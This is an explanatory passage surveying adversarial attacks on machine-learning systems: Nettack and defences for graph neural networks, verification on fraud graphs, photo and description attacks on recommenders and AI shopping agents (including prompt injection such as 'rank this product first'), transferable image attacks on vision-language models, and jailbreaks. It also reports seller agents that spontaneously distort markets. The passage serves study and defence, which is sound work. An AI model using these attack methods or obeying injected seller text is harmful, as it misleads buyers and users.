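H⁽ˡ⁾ holds the nodes' numbers at layer l, W⁽ˡ⁾ holds the learned weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Every node counts as its own neighbour, so dᵤ, the number of u's neighbours, includes u itself. A neighbour with many links therefore has less influence.

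Evasion and poisoning also overlap on graphs. A GCN usually trains on the whole graph, including the nodes whose labels it must predict, so an attacker who adds links to one of those nodes also changes the training data. Researchers test evasion by keeping the trained model fixed, and poisoning by retraining it on the altered graph.

### How Nettack chooses its changes

The best-known attack is Nettack, introduced in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018). It adds and removes edges and also changes features, which in a citation network are the words in a paper's abstract. A direct attack alters the target node itself, while an influencer attack can alter only other nodes, like the hijacked neighbours above. Each changed edge or word uses one unit of the attack's budget.

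Nettack works as follows:

1. Train a surrogate model on the unaltered graph.
2. List every edge and word that the attacker may change without failing two plausibility tests.
3. Calculate how much each change would help.
4. Make the most helpful change.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the altered graph until the budget runs out.

The surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the nonlinear function, so the two layers collapse into the product Â²XW. X contains the nodes' features, and W is a single table of weights. For a target v with the correct label c₀, Nettack tries to raise

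max over c ≠ c₀ of [Â²XW]ᵥ,c − [Â²XW]ᵥ,c₀,

which is the best wrong label's score minus the correct label's score. Once this is positive, the surrogate misclassifies the target.

Nettack calculates the exact effect of changing each edge on the surrogate, rather than following the gradient as an image attack would. An edge is either present or absent, but the gradient describes the effect of adding a tiny fraction of one, and Zügner and colleagues found that it sometimes pointed the wrong way. The exact calculation is fast because only nodes within two steps of the target matter, and a formula updates the affected entries of Â² without recomputing the rest.

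Words are easier, because the surrogate is linear in them. Adding word i to node u changes the score by

[Â²]ᵥᵤ (Wᵢ,c − Wᵢ,c₀),

or the influence of u on the target multiplied by how much more the word favours the wrong label. If the influence is 0.2 and the word adds 1.5 to the wrong label and 0.3 to the correct one, the score rises by 0.24. If the best available edge would raise it by 0.40, Nettack changes the edge first. This greedy choice is quick but can miss a pair of changes that work well only together.

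### Keeping the graph plausible

Nobody can check a large graph by eye, so Zügner and colleagues replaced visual inspection with two statistical tests. The first concerns degrees, meaning how many neighbours the nodes have. In many real networks, the number of nodes with degree d falls roughly in proportion to d^(−α). Nettack fits this curve to the original graph, to the altered graph and to both together, and compares the log-likelihoods l:

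Λ = 2[l(original) + l(altered) − l(both together)]

A large Λ means that two separate curves fit much better than one, which suggests tampering. Nettack accepts a change only if Λ stays below 0.004, a threshold so strict that 95% of pairs of samples from the same distribution would fail.

The other test stops the attack from adding words that look out of place. It computes the probability of reaching the new word by picking a random word in the abstract, then a random word that has appeared alongside it in some other abstract. Suppose an abstract contains "neural", which has appeared with 4 other words, and "method", which has appeared with 10. The highest possible probability is ½ × (1/4 + 1/10) = 0.175, and Nettack requires more than half of that, or 0.0875. A new word that has appeared only with "neural" scores 0.125 and passes, while one that has appeared only with "method" scores 0.05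 and fails, because appearing with a common word is weak evidence about the topic.

The word test changed which words the attack added. Without the tests, the attack added "david" to papers on neural networks, although no paper in that class had contained the word. With the tests, it tended to add words such as "probabilistic", which had already occurred 25 times in the class.

The degree test has proved less useful. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, left it out of their attacks. They point out that the overall pattern of degrees has no clear relation to any one node's correct label, and that an earlier attack had satisfied the test with almost no loss of strength.

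### What Nettack achieved

Zügner and colleagues tested the attack on two citation networks, Cora-ML (2,810 papers) and Citeseer (2,110 papers), and on a network of 1,222 political blogs. The models had labels for at most 20% of the nodes. In each of five runs, they attacked 40 nodes that the surrogate had classified correctly: the 10 classified with the most confidence, the 10 with the least, and 20 others chosen at random. The budget was the target's number of neighbours plus two, which is also the number the simple averaging example requires (5 for three neighbours, 32 for thirty).

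The table shows the percentage of targets that models classified correctly after retraining on the altered graph. CLN is another network that combines information from neighbours. DeepWalk learns from the edges alone and ignores words.

| Attack | GCN, Cora-ML | GCN, Citeseer | GCN, blogs | CLN, Cora-ML | DeepWalk, Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 88 | 93 | 84 | 82 |
| Random links to nodes with other labels | 61 | 60 | 36 | 52 | 46 |
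| Gradient method | 3 | 7 | 41 | 18 | 10 |
| Nettack, direct | 1 | 2 | 6 | 17 | 2 |
| Nettack, influencer | 67 | 62 | 86 | 68 | 59 |

The direct attack also defeated nearly every target when the GCN stayed fixed. Nettack had used only its linear surrogate, so its success against CLN and DeepWalk shows that the altered graphs transfer. Transfer was weakest on the blogs, where CLN still classified 47% of the targets correctly. Influencer attacks did much less damage, as the averaging example suggests. Each could use only five randomly chosen neighbours of the target.

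The attacker does not need to see the whole graph. With access to only the 10% of Cora-ML nearest to the target, Nettack's direct attacks still did substantial damage. Influencer attacks needed more changes and access to about 75% of the graph.

These figures depend heavily on how many changes the attack is allowed. It can make four changes to the links of a paper with two neighbours, which can leave the paper with more false links than real ones. Even random links lowered the GCN's accuracy on the blogs from 93% to 36%, so part of Nettack's success comes from the number of changes rather than how well it chooses them.

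### Cleaning the graph

Early attacks tended to link nodes with little in common, so several defences look for such links. Jaccard-GCN compares the features of each linked pair and removes the edge if they share too few. For example, two abstracts with ten listed words each and two words in common have a similarity of 2/18, or 0.11. GNNGuard makes a similar comparison in every layer, dropping edges between very dissimilar nodes and weighting the rest by how similar their nodes are.

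Other defences try to recover the original graph. SVD-GCN keeps only the broadest patterns in the table of connections, on the theory that false edges mostly affect fine detail. ProGNN learns a cleaned graph while training the classifier. It penalises a graph that differs greatly from the one it received, has many edges, lacks broad patterns or links nodes with different features.

A model can also limit the effect of a few extreme values among a node's neighbours. Soft-Median-GDC does this by replacing the average with something close to a median. This would not have protected the account in the first example, because the median of five values of −1 and four of +1 is still −1.

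Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 defences and tested seven popular ones, including these five. They chose the seven before running any experiments, so they did not pick easy cases. Nearly all the original tests had used non-adaptive attacks, usually altering a graph to fool an undefended GCN and then giving the same graph to the defended model. Many image defences had also looked strong because they were tested only against non-adaptive attacks.

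Their adaptive attacks had full knowledge of each defence. Against Jaccard-GCN, an attacker can ignore edges that the filter would remove and search among the rest. The researchers developed a working version in about half an hour. The attack on SVD-GCN took three days, because the step that simplifies the graph gives unstable gradients. During the attack, they replaced that step with an estimate of how much of each new edge would survive it. The estimate led the attack towards nodes with many connections, whose edges the defence tends to preserve. After the attack changed 2% of the edges in Cora-ML, or about 100, accuracy across the network was below 24%.

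The attacks used several kinds of search. The simplest tried every possible edge near a target node and kept the most harmful one. This search usually worked best against single nodes. For attacks on the whole network, a version of projected gradient descent temporarily allowed fractions of an edge. It then treated each fraction as the probability of changing that edge, drew 100 graphs with only whole edges within the limit on edge changes, and kept the most harmful graph. Another attack, Metattack, calculates how changing each edge would affect the model's errors after retraining, adds or removes the edge that would do the most harm, and repeats.

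Mujkanovic and colleagues compared defences across budgets by plotting accuracy against the number of changed edges. For attacks on the whole network, they stopped where accuracy fell to that of a model that ignores edges, since a defender would then do better to discard the graph. The area under the curve was 40% smaller on average with adaptive attacks than with the usual transferred ones. Almost half the defences did worse than an ordinary GCN, which the researchers had tuned just as carefully. GRAND, which trains on randomly incomplete features, and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage in some tests, though less than their designers had reported.

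This is strong evidence against the reported gains, but the experiments used only two small citation networks. The study also left out adversarial training, which Mujkanovic and colleagues consider an unsolved problem for altered edges. If an attacker has already poisoned the graph, training a model to resist small changes to that graph may reinforce the attack.

The same weakness affects newer graph models that learn from large amounts of data before users adapt them to a task. Users do this by training only a small "prompt", a set of numbers added to the nodes' features. In *GPROMPTSHIELD*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked the new task's data with Metattack and found that this badly degraded the performance of existing prompts, even though the main model had learned from clean graphs. They propose different prompts for nodes that look vulnerable, such as those with few links, and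 also report testing them against adaptive attacks.

### The 2026 benchmark

Results from different papers are hard to compare because researchers have used different targets, data splits and model settings. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) therefore reran seven attacks under one protocol in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, on ordinary models and on models with recent defences. The project took about 453,000 training runs.

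The nodes in each dataset were split into training, validation and test sets in five ways, and every model was tuned on clean data before it was attacked. The attacker knew the training data and labels but not the model, and could change one to five edges per target. The 50 targets included the 10 nodes with the most neighbours, the 10 with the fewest, and others chosen by the model's confidence or at random. Nettack's original method of choosing targets, which many later papers copied, ignored how many neighbours a node had.

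One of the seven attacks was a deliberately naive baseline that picks edges by the nodes' degrees and features, without a gradient or a surrogate model. The table shows the percentage of target nodes that an undefended GCN misclassified after one edge was changed and the model was retrained. FGA and PR-BCD are gradient attacks. Linked nodes usually share a label in the first three datasets, but often do not in Squirrel and Chameleon.

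| Dataset | Nettack | FGA | PR-BCD | Naive baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 33.5 | 30.0 | 32.8 | 15.5 |
| Citeseer | 36.4 | 31.9 | 34.3 | 16.3 |
| PubMed | 34.1 | 35.3 | 29.6 | 9.7 |
| Squirrel | 2.8 | 63.9 | 70.3 | 34.7 |
| Chameleon | 7.9 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 35.6 |

Nettack was the best attack overall on the first three datasets but the second worst on the other two, Squirrel and Chameleon, where even the naive baseline beat it. The baseline's results on those two varied by more than 20 percentage points between runs, so its exact scores are unreliable. Against defended models on the first three datasets, the baseline was the most successful attack in 18 of 45 poisoning tests and 19 of 45 evasion tests. Much of the other attacks' sophistication therefore brought no benefit against defended models.

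Tuning the target model also changed the misclassification rate, by an average of about 15 percentage points for one combination of attack and model. Tuned models were generally easier to fool on Cora and Citeseer but sometimes harder on PubMed.

Nodes with many neighbours were much harder to attack. Ngo and colleagues report misclassification rates of only 5% to 28% for them in the first three datasets, without any defence. In the 2018 tests, Nettack fooled the GCN on 95% of nodes with at least 100 neighbours, but it could make more than 100 changes to each node, whereas the benchmark allowed at most five. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the number of changes needed to flip a node is usually proportional to its degree. Well-connected accounts are therefore safer if each link takes the attacker money or effort, but a new account with two or three links remains exposed.

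GNNGuard was the best defence on the first three datasets. With one changed edge, models using it misclassified only about 5% of targets in evasion tests and 6% in poisoning tests. These results do not settle earlier doubts about GNNGuard, because Ngo and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get around each defence's main mechanism. On Chameleon, GNNGuard removed every edge in the graph, so no attack on the edges could succeed, but the model also lost all the information in them.

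On a larger graph of 169,343 papers, only three of the seven attacks finished within 120 hours. The most successful, SGA, works on a small part of the graph around each target. It fooled a GCN on 37% of targets with one change and 59% with five. Attackers on a platform with millions of accounts would also need a method that works on a small neighbourhood.

### Proofs for fraud graphs

Exact verification either finds a change within a stated set that fools the model or proves that none does. In the first example, an attacker limited to two changes can do no better than add two links, which gives an average of (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. The account's label is therefore safe against up to two changes.

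The calculation is harder with several layers and many numbers per node, because the change that most lowers one number may raise another. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025) use a general-purpose solver in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*. Each edge that the attacker may change becomes a yes-or-no variable, and each feature gets an allowed range. The solver searches for values that satisfy the network's equations and give a wrong label at least as high a score as the predicted one.

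The program GNNev starts with only the equations for the last layer and loose limits on that layer's inputs. If no wrong label can get the highest score even within those limits, the proof is complete. Otherwise, it adds the equations for the previous layer and tries again.

Liu and colleagues applied this to two fraud datasets. The Amazon graph has 11,944 users, with an edge between users who reviewed the same product. The Yelp graph has 45,954 reviews, with an edge between reviews by the same person. Each network had three layers and combined neighbours' values by taking their sum, maximum or mean. The mean version was the most accurate on both datasets (97.6% on Amazon and 80.5% on Yelp), but on Amazon it was also the easiest to fool by changing edges. Across the datasets, most of the nodes whose classification could be flipped needed three or fewer edge changes.

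Altering features also changed labels. One of the 25 features in the Amazon data is the length of the username. Letting GNNev set this length to anything from 1 to 10 changed the label of 29.1% of the nodes tested. Varying the most harmful single feature in the two datasets changed the label of 75.8%, although that test allowed any value between the lowest and highest in the data. GNNev can also vary the features of nearby nodes, so these figures may include changes that one fraudster could not make alone.

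The results don't cover the best-connected nodes, because Liu and colleagues tested 1,000 nodes from each graph and chose only those with between 2 and 200 others within three steps. For added edges, they allowed just one randomly chosen new link to each node, so a proof of safety in that test is little evidence of safety against a fraudster who can choose among thousands of links.

Verification slows as the list of changeable edges grows. With 30 such edges and no limit on the number of changes, there are more than a billion possible graphs. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) shows that the problem is NP-complete even for a fixed network. Their program runs quick checks, and when a check returns "unknown", it checks two cases separately, one with a particular edge present and one with it absent. Liu and colleagues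 acknowledge that this program is faster than their own, though it handles only changes to edges. Exact methods still work only for very small networks, with about three layers.

### Which edges can an attacker change?

Both verification programs require a list of "fragile" edges, the ones an attacker may add or remove, which serves the same purpose as the mask on a loan application. Most attack experiments limit the attacker only by a budget. A direct Nettack attack can link its target to almost any node, and the attacks on whole networks can alter an edge between two strangers. Zügner and colleagues mention hijacked accounts and fake friendships as scenarios for making such changes, not as recorded attacks.

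A real attacker's options depend on how the platform defines an edge. In the Amazon graph, a fraudster who reviews a popular product gains a link to everyone else who reviewed it. A single review might add hundreds of edges, so assuming a budget of five edges would greatly understate what this attacker can do. Removing a link to another user is harder, because the fraudster must delete their own review of every product both users reviewed. In the Yelp graph, a fraudster can avoid links between fake reviews by posting each one from a new account, but cannot link a fake review to an honest person's reviews without taking over that person's account.

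The links an attacker needs also depend on the attacker's aim. A fraudster who wants to look honest needs links to honest accounts, whose owners can refuse if the network requires consent for friendships. Someone who wants the model to flag an innocent rival needs links from suspicious accounts. These accounts are easy to create, but on such a network the rival has to accept the links.

Many links, such as following an account or citing a paper, do not need the other party's consent. Nettack treats these links as mutual, so a paper that cites five others is affected as much as if those five had cited it. A platform can instead count links in one direction only. If it counts the accounts that a user follows, fraudsters can improve their own scores by following honest people. Counting a user's followers prevents this, but fraudsters can then damage a rival by following the rival from accounts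 that the model already scores poorly.

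## Product recommendation: altered images and descriptions

An online shop's sales records also form a graph, with an edge from each customer to every product they have bought. A recommender uses these records to predict what else each customer might want. It produces a ranked list instead of a label, so a seller who wants to manipulate it only has to raise a product's score above those of the products now at the top, rather than past a fixed threshold.

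### From a photograph to a score

Many recommenders describe each user and each item by a vector, a short list of numbers learned from past purchases. To score an item for a user, the recommender multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. For a user with the vector (0.8, −0.2) and a pair of shoes with the vector (0.5, 0.3), the score is

0.8 × 0.5 + (−0.2) × 0.3 = 0.34.

A rival pair scores 0.40 and ranks higher. If the seller can shift the shoes' vector to (0.6, 0.2), the shoes' score rises to 0.44 and they overtake the rival. For a user with the vector (−0.2, 0.8), however, the same shift lowers the shoes' score from 0.14 to 0.04.

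A new product has no purchases from which to learn a vector, which is called the cold-start problem. *VBPR* (He and McAuley, 2015) reduces this problem by also using the product's photograph. A network already trained to classify images turns the photograph into 4,096 numbers, and a learned matrix E condenses these to about 20. The model was tested on women's clothing from Amazon, measuring the chance that it ranks a product the user chose above one the user did not. Random guessing would give 0.50. Adding photographs raised the result from 0.70 to 0.78 overall, and from 0.53 to 0.68 for products with little or no history.

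Tang, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System*, use a slightly simpler score:

score = p · (q + Ec)

Here p is the user's vector, q is the part of the item's vector that comes from purchases, and c holds the image features. In the example, q might be (0.2, 0.1) and Ec (0.3, 0.2). The seller cannot edit q, but a new photograph that changes Ec to (0.4, 0.1) produces the whole shift. For a new product, q is zero, so the photograph determines the item's entire vector. Text can enter the score in the same way, through a network that turns a title or description into numbers.

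### How far altered photographs rose

*A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues, 2020) showed how a seller could find such a photograph without knowing the recommender's parameters. The seller needs to know how each pixel affects the score. By the chain rule, this is the effect of the pixels on the image features multiplied by the effect of the features on the score. The image network is usually public, so the seller can calculate the first effect exactly. To estimate the second, the seller uploads slightly different versions of the photograph and checks how the product's score or rank changes for an account created for this purpose. Cohen and colleagues used 32 versions for each of 20 steps, or 640 uploads, and changed each pixel value by at most 1 on the 0–255 scale per step.

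The table shows how often a randomly chosen product reached a target customer's top 20. Before the attack, this almost never happened.

| What the attacker can see | Clothing | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 91% | 60% |
| The product's score | 58% | 27% |
| The product's rank | 53% | 27% |
| The product's rank, if it is in the top 1% | 23% | 50% |

In the clothing catalogue of 455,412 products, replacing an item's photograph with that of the most popular product in its category moved the item up by thousands of places on average, but hardly ever into the top 20. The electronics results are surprising because photographs improved that recommender's accuracy by only 2%. An input that adds little to accuracy can still give an attacker influence over the ranking. The figures are rough because each is based on 100 pairs of users and products.

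They also assume that the attacker has copied the target customer's purchase history. When the attacker targeted all customers and could see only the top 1% of the ranking, the product reached the top 20 for about 1.6% of customers. Raising the score for one randomly chosen user often lowered it for many others, as in the example with two users.

Liu and Larson (2021), in *Adversarial Item Promotion*, concentrated on new products, partly because a platform can forbid sellers to replace a photograph once a product has started to sell. Such a rule would also obstruct an attack that needs 640 uploads. They compared three attackers:

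- An insider knows the users' vectors and raises the product's score across all users.
- An expert knows only the image network and alters the photograph until its features resemble those of a bestseller, in this case a pair of Levi's jeans.
- An ordinary seller pastes a picture of the jeans beside the shoes for sale, with a caption suggesting that they match.

The next table gives the percentage of about 34,000 Amazon users for whom the product reached the top five. AlexRank compares photographs directly, while DVBPR trains its own image network. AMR is Tang and colleagues' adversarially trained version of VBPR.

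| Attacker | AlexRank | VBPR | DVBPR | AMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Ordinary seller | 0.17 | 0.27 | 1.81 | 0.07 |
| Expert | 0.36 | 1.50 | 6.46 | 1.85 |
| Insider | 82.96 | 26.78 | 72.11 | 74.76 |

The insider raised the number of users from 35 to more than 20,000 on average over the first three systems. Few sellers have an insider's knowledge, so the other rows matter more in practice. The expert's best result is still about 2,200 users for a single photograph. The pasted jeans had far fewer, but that attack required only an image editor, and a limit on pixel changes does not apply to it. Customers would see nothing wrong with the picture.

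The insider and the expert could change each pixel value by up to 32, four times the usual limit, and changes that large can leave visible marks. In a smaller test with the usual limit of 8, the insider still reached 82% of users on AlexRank and 32% on VBPR, but only 4% on DVBPR.

Most earlier attacks on recommenders used fake user profiles, a practice called shilling. *Recent Developments in Recommender Systems* (2023) classes it as data poisoning, because the attacker adds invented users and ratings to the training data. Fake accounts that buy the shoes together with other products the first user likes would change q when the shop next retrains its model. An altered photograph changes Ec instead, and takes effect without retraining. A shop can look for fake profiles by examining how accounts behave, but this check may miss an altered photograph, which can come from a genuine seller with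 genuine customers. Cohen and colleagues' attacker does create accounts, but uses them to observe the ranking.

### What adversarial training recovered

Tang and colleagues trained AMR against small changes to the image features, because changing the pixels would have meant running the whole image network at every training step. They scored each user's top ten recommendations, giving more credit when the product the user actually chose appeared near the top. On Amazon data, a moderate attack lowered this score by 30.4% for VBPR and 5.3% for AMR. An attack twice as large lowered it by 67.7% for VBPR and 20.2% for AMR. AMR also did about 5% better than VBPR on unaltered data, whereas adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on unaltered pictures.

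These results do not carry over to a seller who alters pixels to promote one product. Tang and colleagues' attack was designed to worsen the ranking in general, and it did not alter any photographs. In Liu and Larson's test, the insider reached 75% of users on AMR but only 27% on VBPR.

A shop can also adversarially train the image network itself. Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study of DNNs Robustification Inefficacy in Protecting Visual Recommenders*, altered photographs of sandals so that the network would classify them as running shoes, a much more popular category. Projected gradient descent fooled an ordinary network on all the photographs and an adversarially trained one on 24%. Adversarial training protected the recommender less than it protected the classifier. In the VBPR recommender, the attack multiplied the sandals' presence in top-20 lists by 2.5 when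 the network was ordinary and doubled it when the network was adversarially trained.

Part of that doubling may not be due to the attack. Anelli and colleagues retrained the recommender on the altered photographs, and the sandals' presence roughly doubled even under attacks that hardly changed the trained network's features. Their comparison of attacks on the ordinary network is more informative. One attack fooled it on 89% of the photographs but slightly reduced the sandals' presence in the lists. The recommender uses the network's features rather than the label "running shoe", so a wrong label is a poor guide to how far a product will rise.

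Liu and Larson also tried compressing the photographs and reducing the number of brightness levels. These defences almost never stopped the insider. They stopped the expert in some cases, but often only at strengths that would remove much of the product information the recommender needs.

### Descriptions written for an AI buyer

A shopping assistant built on a language model reads a customer's request together with the titles, descriptions, prices and sometimes photographs of several products, then picks one without needing a vector for each customer. A seller can therefore try to get a product picked by rewording its description.

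In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested altered product descriptions in a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. Three models acted as buyers: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A seller's AI agent received sales data on the competing products and rewrote one product's description once. That product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model, and the gain was statistically significant in 25% of the experiments.

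With eight products, an equal share is 12.5%, so a gain of 6 points is worth having. Position on the page matters more. Allouah and colleagues model the chance that the buyer picks product j as

exp(Uⱼ) / Σ exp(Uₖ),

where U is a product's appeal to the model and the sum covers all eight products. Raising a share from 12.5% to 18.5% takes an increase in U of about 0.46. Moving from the bottom row to the top adds 1.05 for GPT-4.1. By the same estimates, GPT-4.1 would choose one of eight identical products 37% of the time if it stood in the top left corner, but only 4% of the time in the worst position. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. These preferences can also change suddenly: Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row in a preview version and the top row after its official release. A description tuned to one version may lose its effect in the same way.

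Text has no obvious equivalent of a pixel limit. *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025) lets the attacker change up to 10% of an item's description and requires the new version to stay similar to the old one. The paper uses "poisoning" to mean altering these descriptions. In one of its attacks, a language model adds emotive words, such as "exhilarating" to promote a film or "lackluster" to demote it.

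Small edits to a product's title may not be enough to promote it, however. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) tested altered titles on recommenders that use a language model to predict a customer's next choice. Attacks that left titles nearly unchanged had limited or unstable effects. The strongest attack rewrote titles more freely, adding attributes such as "waterproof" or "long-wearing". Every attack in this comparison also poisoned the training data, so the wording alone did not produce the gains.

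Sellers can automate the search for effective wording. In one attack from *GEO-Bench* (2026), a language model writes up to 60 words of extra product copy, is given the product's new rank, and tries again. Like the program that altered phishing pages, this attack needs no gradients. Other methods use a ranking model's gradients to choose the text token by token. According to *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025), earlier attacks of this kind had to trade effectiveness against stealth, so its method also rewards readability. *StealthRank* (2025) likewise favours fluent text and avoids obvious trigger words.

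### Persuasion, false claims and instructions

A seller can also write "rank this product first" in a description. This is prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an outsider as an instruction. Altered wording instead changes the model's assessment of the product. *E-GEO* (2025) tests the two separately, among fourteen ways of rewriting descriptions. One adds directions to the ranking system, and another adds superlatives and guarantees that nobody can verify. In the attack described above, *GEO-Bench* forbids instructions to the AI and words such as "rank" and "best".

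A platform can defend against commands in product descriptions by searching for them or by training its model to ignore them. Neither measure helps against a fluent but false statement that a jacket is waterproof, because the model is supposed to take a jacket's properties into account.

Errors are also harder to define here than in spam or fraud detection. A rewritten description may mention a real advantage that the original left out, and the buyer may then be right to choose the product. Shops improve their photographs for human customers too. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) tests edits that change a photograph's background or add people but leave the product unchanged. Allouah and colleagues' figures show that wording changes what models buy, but they don't show whether the models' users end up with worse products.

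*Toolflation* (2026) comes closer to measuring harm by counting claims unsupported by the facts about a product. In its simulated markets, ten seller agents compete for an AI buyer and rewrite their descriptions before each of nineteen rounds. The sellers run on recent production models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the study reports that they distort the markets spontaneously. Dishonest descriptions may therefore come from ordinary competition as well as from deliberate attacks on a model.

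*SCI-Defense* (2026) considers how a platform could counter persuasive text in product descriptions, including invented customer reviews and passages that imitate a reasoned comparison but conclude in favour of the seller's product. Because the platform sees the request and all the competing descriptions before the model ranks them, it can have another model examine each description and demote those that look manipulative. In the paper's tests, the seller doesn't know about the defence, so the results don't show how it would perform against an adaptive attack.

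### Images made on public models

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, attacked vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They had no access to the inner workings of these models. They prepared the pictures on several public CLIP models instead. A CLIP model turns images and text into vectors, and gives a picture and a suitable caption similar ones. For a picture x and a target t, the attack looks for an altered picture x′ that solves

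maximise Σ cos(f(x′), f(t)), subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The sum covers the public models f, and the cosine is largest when two vectors point in the same direction. The target can be another picture or a phrase. Zhang and colleagues used 15,000 steps of projected gradient descent, usually with ε = 8/255. They also varied the picture randomly during the search, which makes the result depend less on any one model.

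Liu and Larson's expert attacker shifted the features of shoe images towards those of jeans in much the same way, but used the recommender's own image network. Here the attack depends on the production model responding to images much as the public models do. It often does, because models trained on similar pictures learn similar features, as Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of transferability implies. Using several public models favours changes that affect all of them similarly.

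When Zhang and colleagues started from random noise and aimed for the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking", the resulting image contained a recognisable smoking figure and fragments of the words. The attack had apparently added faint features of the target instead of exploiting a quirk of one model. Images intended to make a model break its rules transfer to other models much less reliably, perhaps because they depend on how a particular model responds as well as on what it detects in the image.

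### Watches, shoes and historical photographs

The product tests asked models to recommend one of the items shown:

| Altered photograph | Target | ε | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 watch, beside a $440 Casio | $10,000 Rolex | 8/255 | All the models tested switched to the $50 watch |
| $400 Apple Watch, beside a $280 Samsung | Toy candy watch | 4/255 | Most models switched to the Samsung |
| Candy watch, on a page of Amazon search results | Apple Watch | 8/255 | The browser agent ChatGPT Atlas recommended the candy |
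| Worn-out shoes, beside new ones | Nike Air Jordans | 16/255 | Grok recommended the worn-out shoes |

The models in the first two tests included GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. The Apple Watch result shows that a seller could use the method to damage a competitor if the seller had a way to replace the competitor's photograph. Most of the models switched in that test according to the paper's text, but all of them did according to a figure caption.

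These examples are individual cases and do not give a success rate for products in general. Zhang and colleagues picked the pictures and targets by hand, which they say was to illustrate a range of outcomes, not only successes. A real seller would also choose carefully, and could test several versions on the model before uploading one. The results are therefore better evidence of what a patient attacker can achieve than of how often a random attempt would work.

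A larger test used eight photographs of well-known events, including the Moon landing and the attacks of September 11. Zhang and colleagues altered each photograph to bring it closer to the phrase "fake news", then asked each model five times whether the event was real. The table shows how many of each model's 40 answers called the event fake.

| Model | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 37.5% |
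| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 19 | 47.5% |
| GPT 5.4 | 27 | 67.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27 | 67.5% |
| Grok 4.2 | 39 | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 40 | 100% |

For seven of the eight photographs, every model gave the wrong answer at least once, but some of these answers may have another cause. ChatGPT, for example, called the Moon landing picture fake because it looked altered or synthetic, and the file had been altered. In a separate test, models that compared an original with its altered version correctly identified the altered one from its visible noise. Some models may therefore have detected the tampering and wrongly answered that the event never happened. Adding random noise of the same size to the photographs would help separate the two explanations. The watch results do not have this problem, since noise alone is unlikely to make a cheap watch look like a better purchase.

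Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on portraits of ten celebrities, altering each one to pass as each of the other nine, which made 90 pictures. Four models failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases, but named the person the attack was aiming for in only 22% to 54%. Hiding what a picture shows is thus easier than making a model identify it as something specific. A seller may find it easier to make a model misidentify a rival's product than to pass off their own as a particular luxury brand.

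### Text in the picture, and possible defences

Pictures with prominent text are harder to disguise because the models can read the text. Zhang and colleagues had to raise ε to 32/255 to pass off one medicine as another, and even then the models' answers often included the real name on the box. When they altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model tested. Altering the whole screenshot worked on several of them, unless the question directed the model to the article's text. A brand name on the packaging may therefore protect a product better than its shape or colour.

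Zhang and colleagues consider adversarial training and randomised smoothing too limited to solve the problem, and say they require too much computation. Repeated attempts can also defeat a partial defence. If a defence stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, a seller who tries 20 versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

They see more promise in changing the system around the model. Cameras could sign their pictures cryptographically, so that a platform can check where an image came from. However, sellers routinely edit product photographs, so a shop would have to accept some edits and reject others. An assistant could also describe what it sees before recommending a product. In the shoe test, Grok revealed the attack by praising the "Air Jordan styling" of an unbranded pair. A shop could automatically compare such remarks with the product's listing, but a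 seller could avoid a contradiction by choosing a better-looking unbranded shoe as the target.

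## Why the problem is called open, and how organisations respond

After more than a decade of research, nobody has trained an image classifier that withstands every small change to its pixels, even for 32-by-32 photographs. Rando and colleagues consider this a bad sign because the problem is simple and precisely defined. Robust accuracy has risen a good deal since 2017, but a leading classifier from 2024 still failed on almost a fifth of the test images, although people could recognise them. Rando and colleagues conclude that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved, while most researchers have moved on to much harder ones.

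### Why language models are harder

Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on large language models are harder to define, defend against and evaluate than altered images. One such attack is the jailbreak, a text that gets a model past its safeguards so that it produces harmful content.

The problem is hard to define because "harmful" has no formal meaning and the attacker has no obvious limits. Researchers can limit how much an image may change, but a jailbreak can be any text of any length, spread over many messages, and some attackers can also retrain the model.

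Adversarial training works on images because a program can follow the gradient to find strong attacks. Text is harder because it consists of separate tokens with nothing in between, and no loss function measures harm. Researchers therefore optimise a substitute goal, such as making the model begin its answer by agreeing to help. The resulting prompts are often gibberish. In a 2024 comparison that Rando and colleagues cite, people working by hand found stronger attacks than programs did, though programs may have caught up since. Developers mostly train their models against attacks they already know, so the models remain vulnerable to new ones, as the spam filter was to lookalike letters it had never seen.

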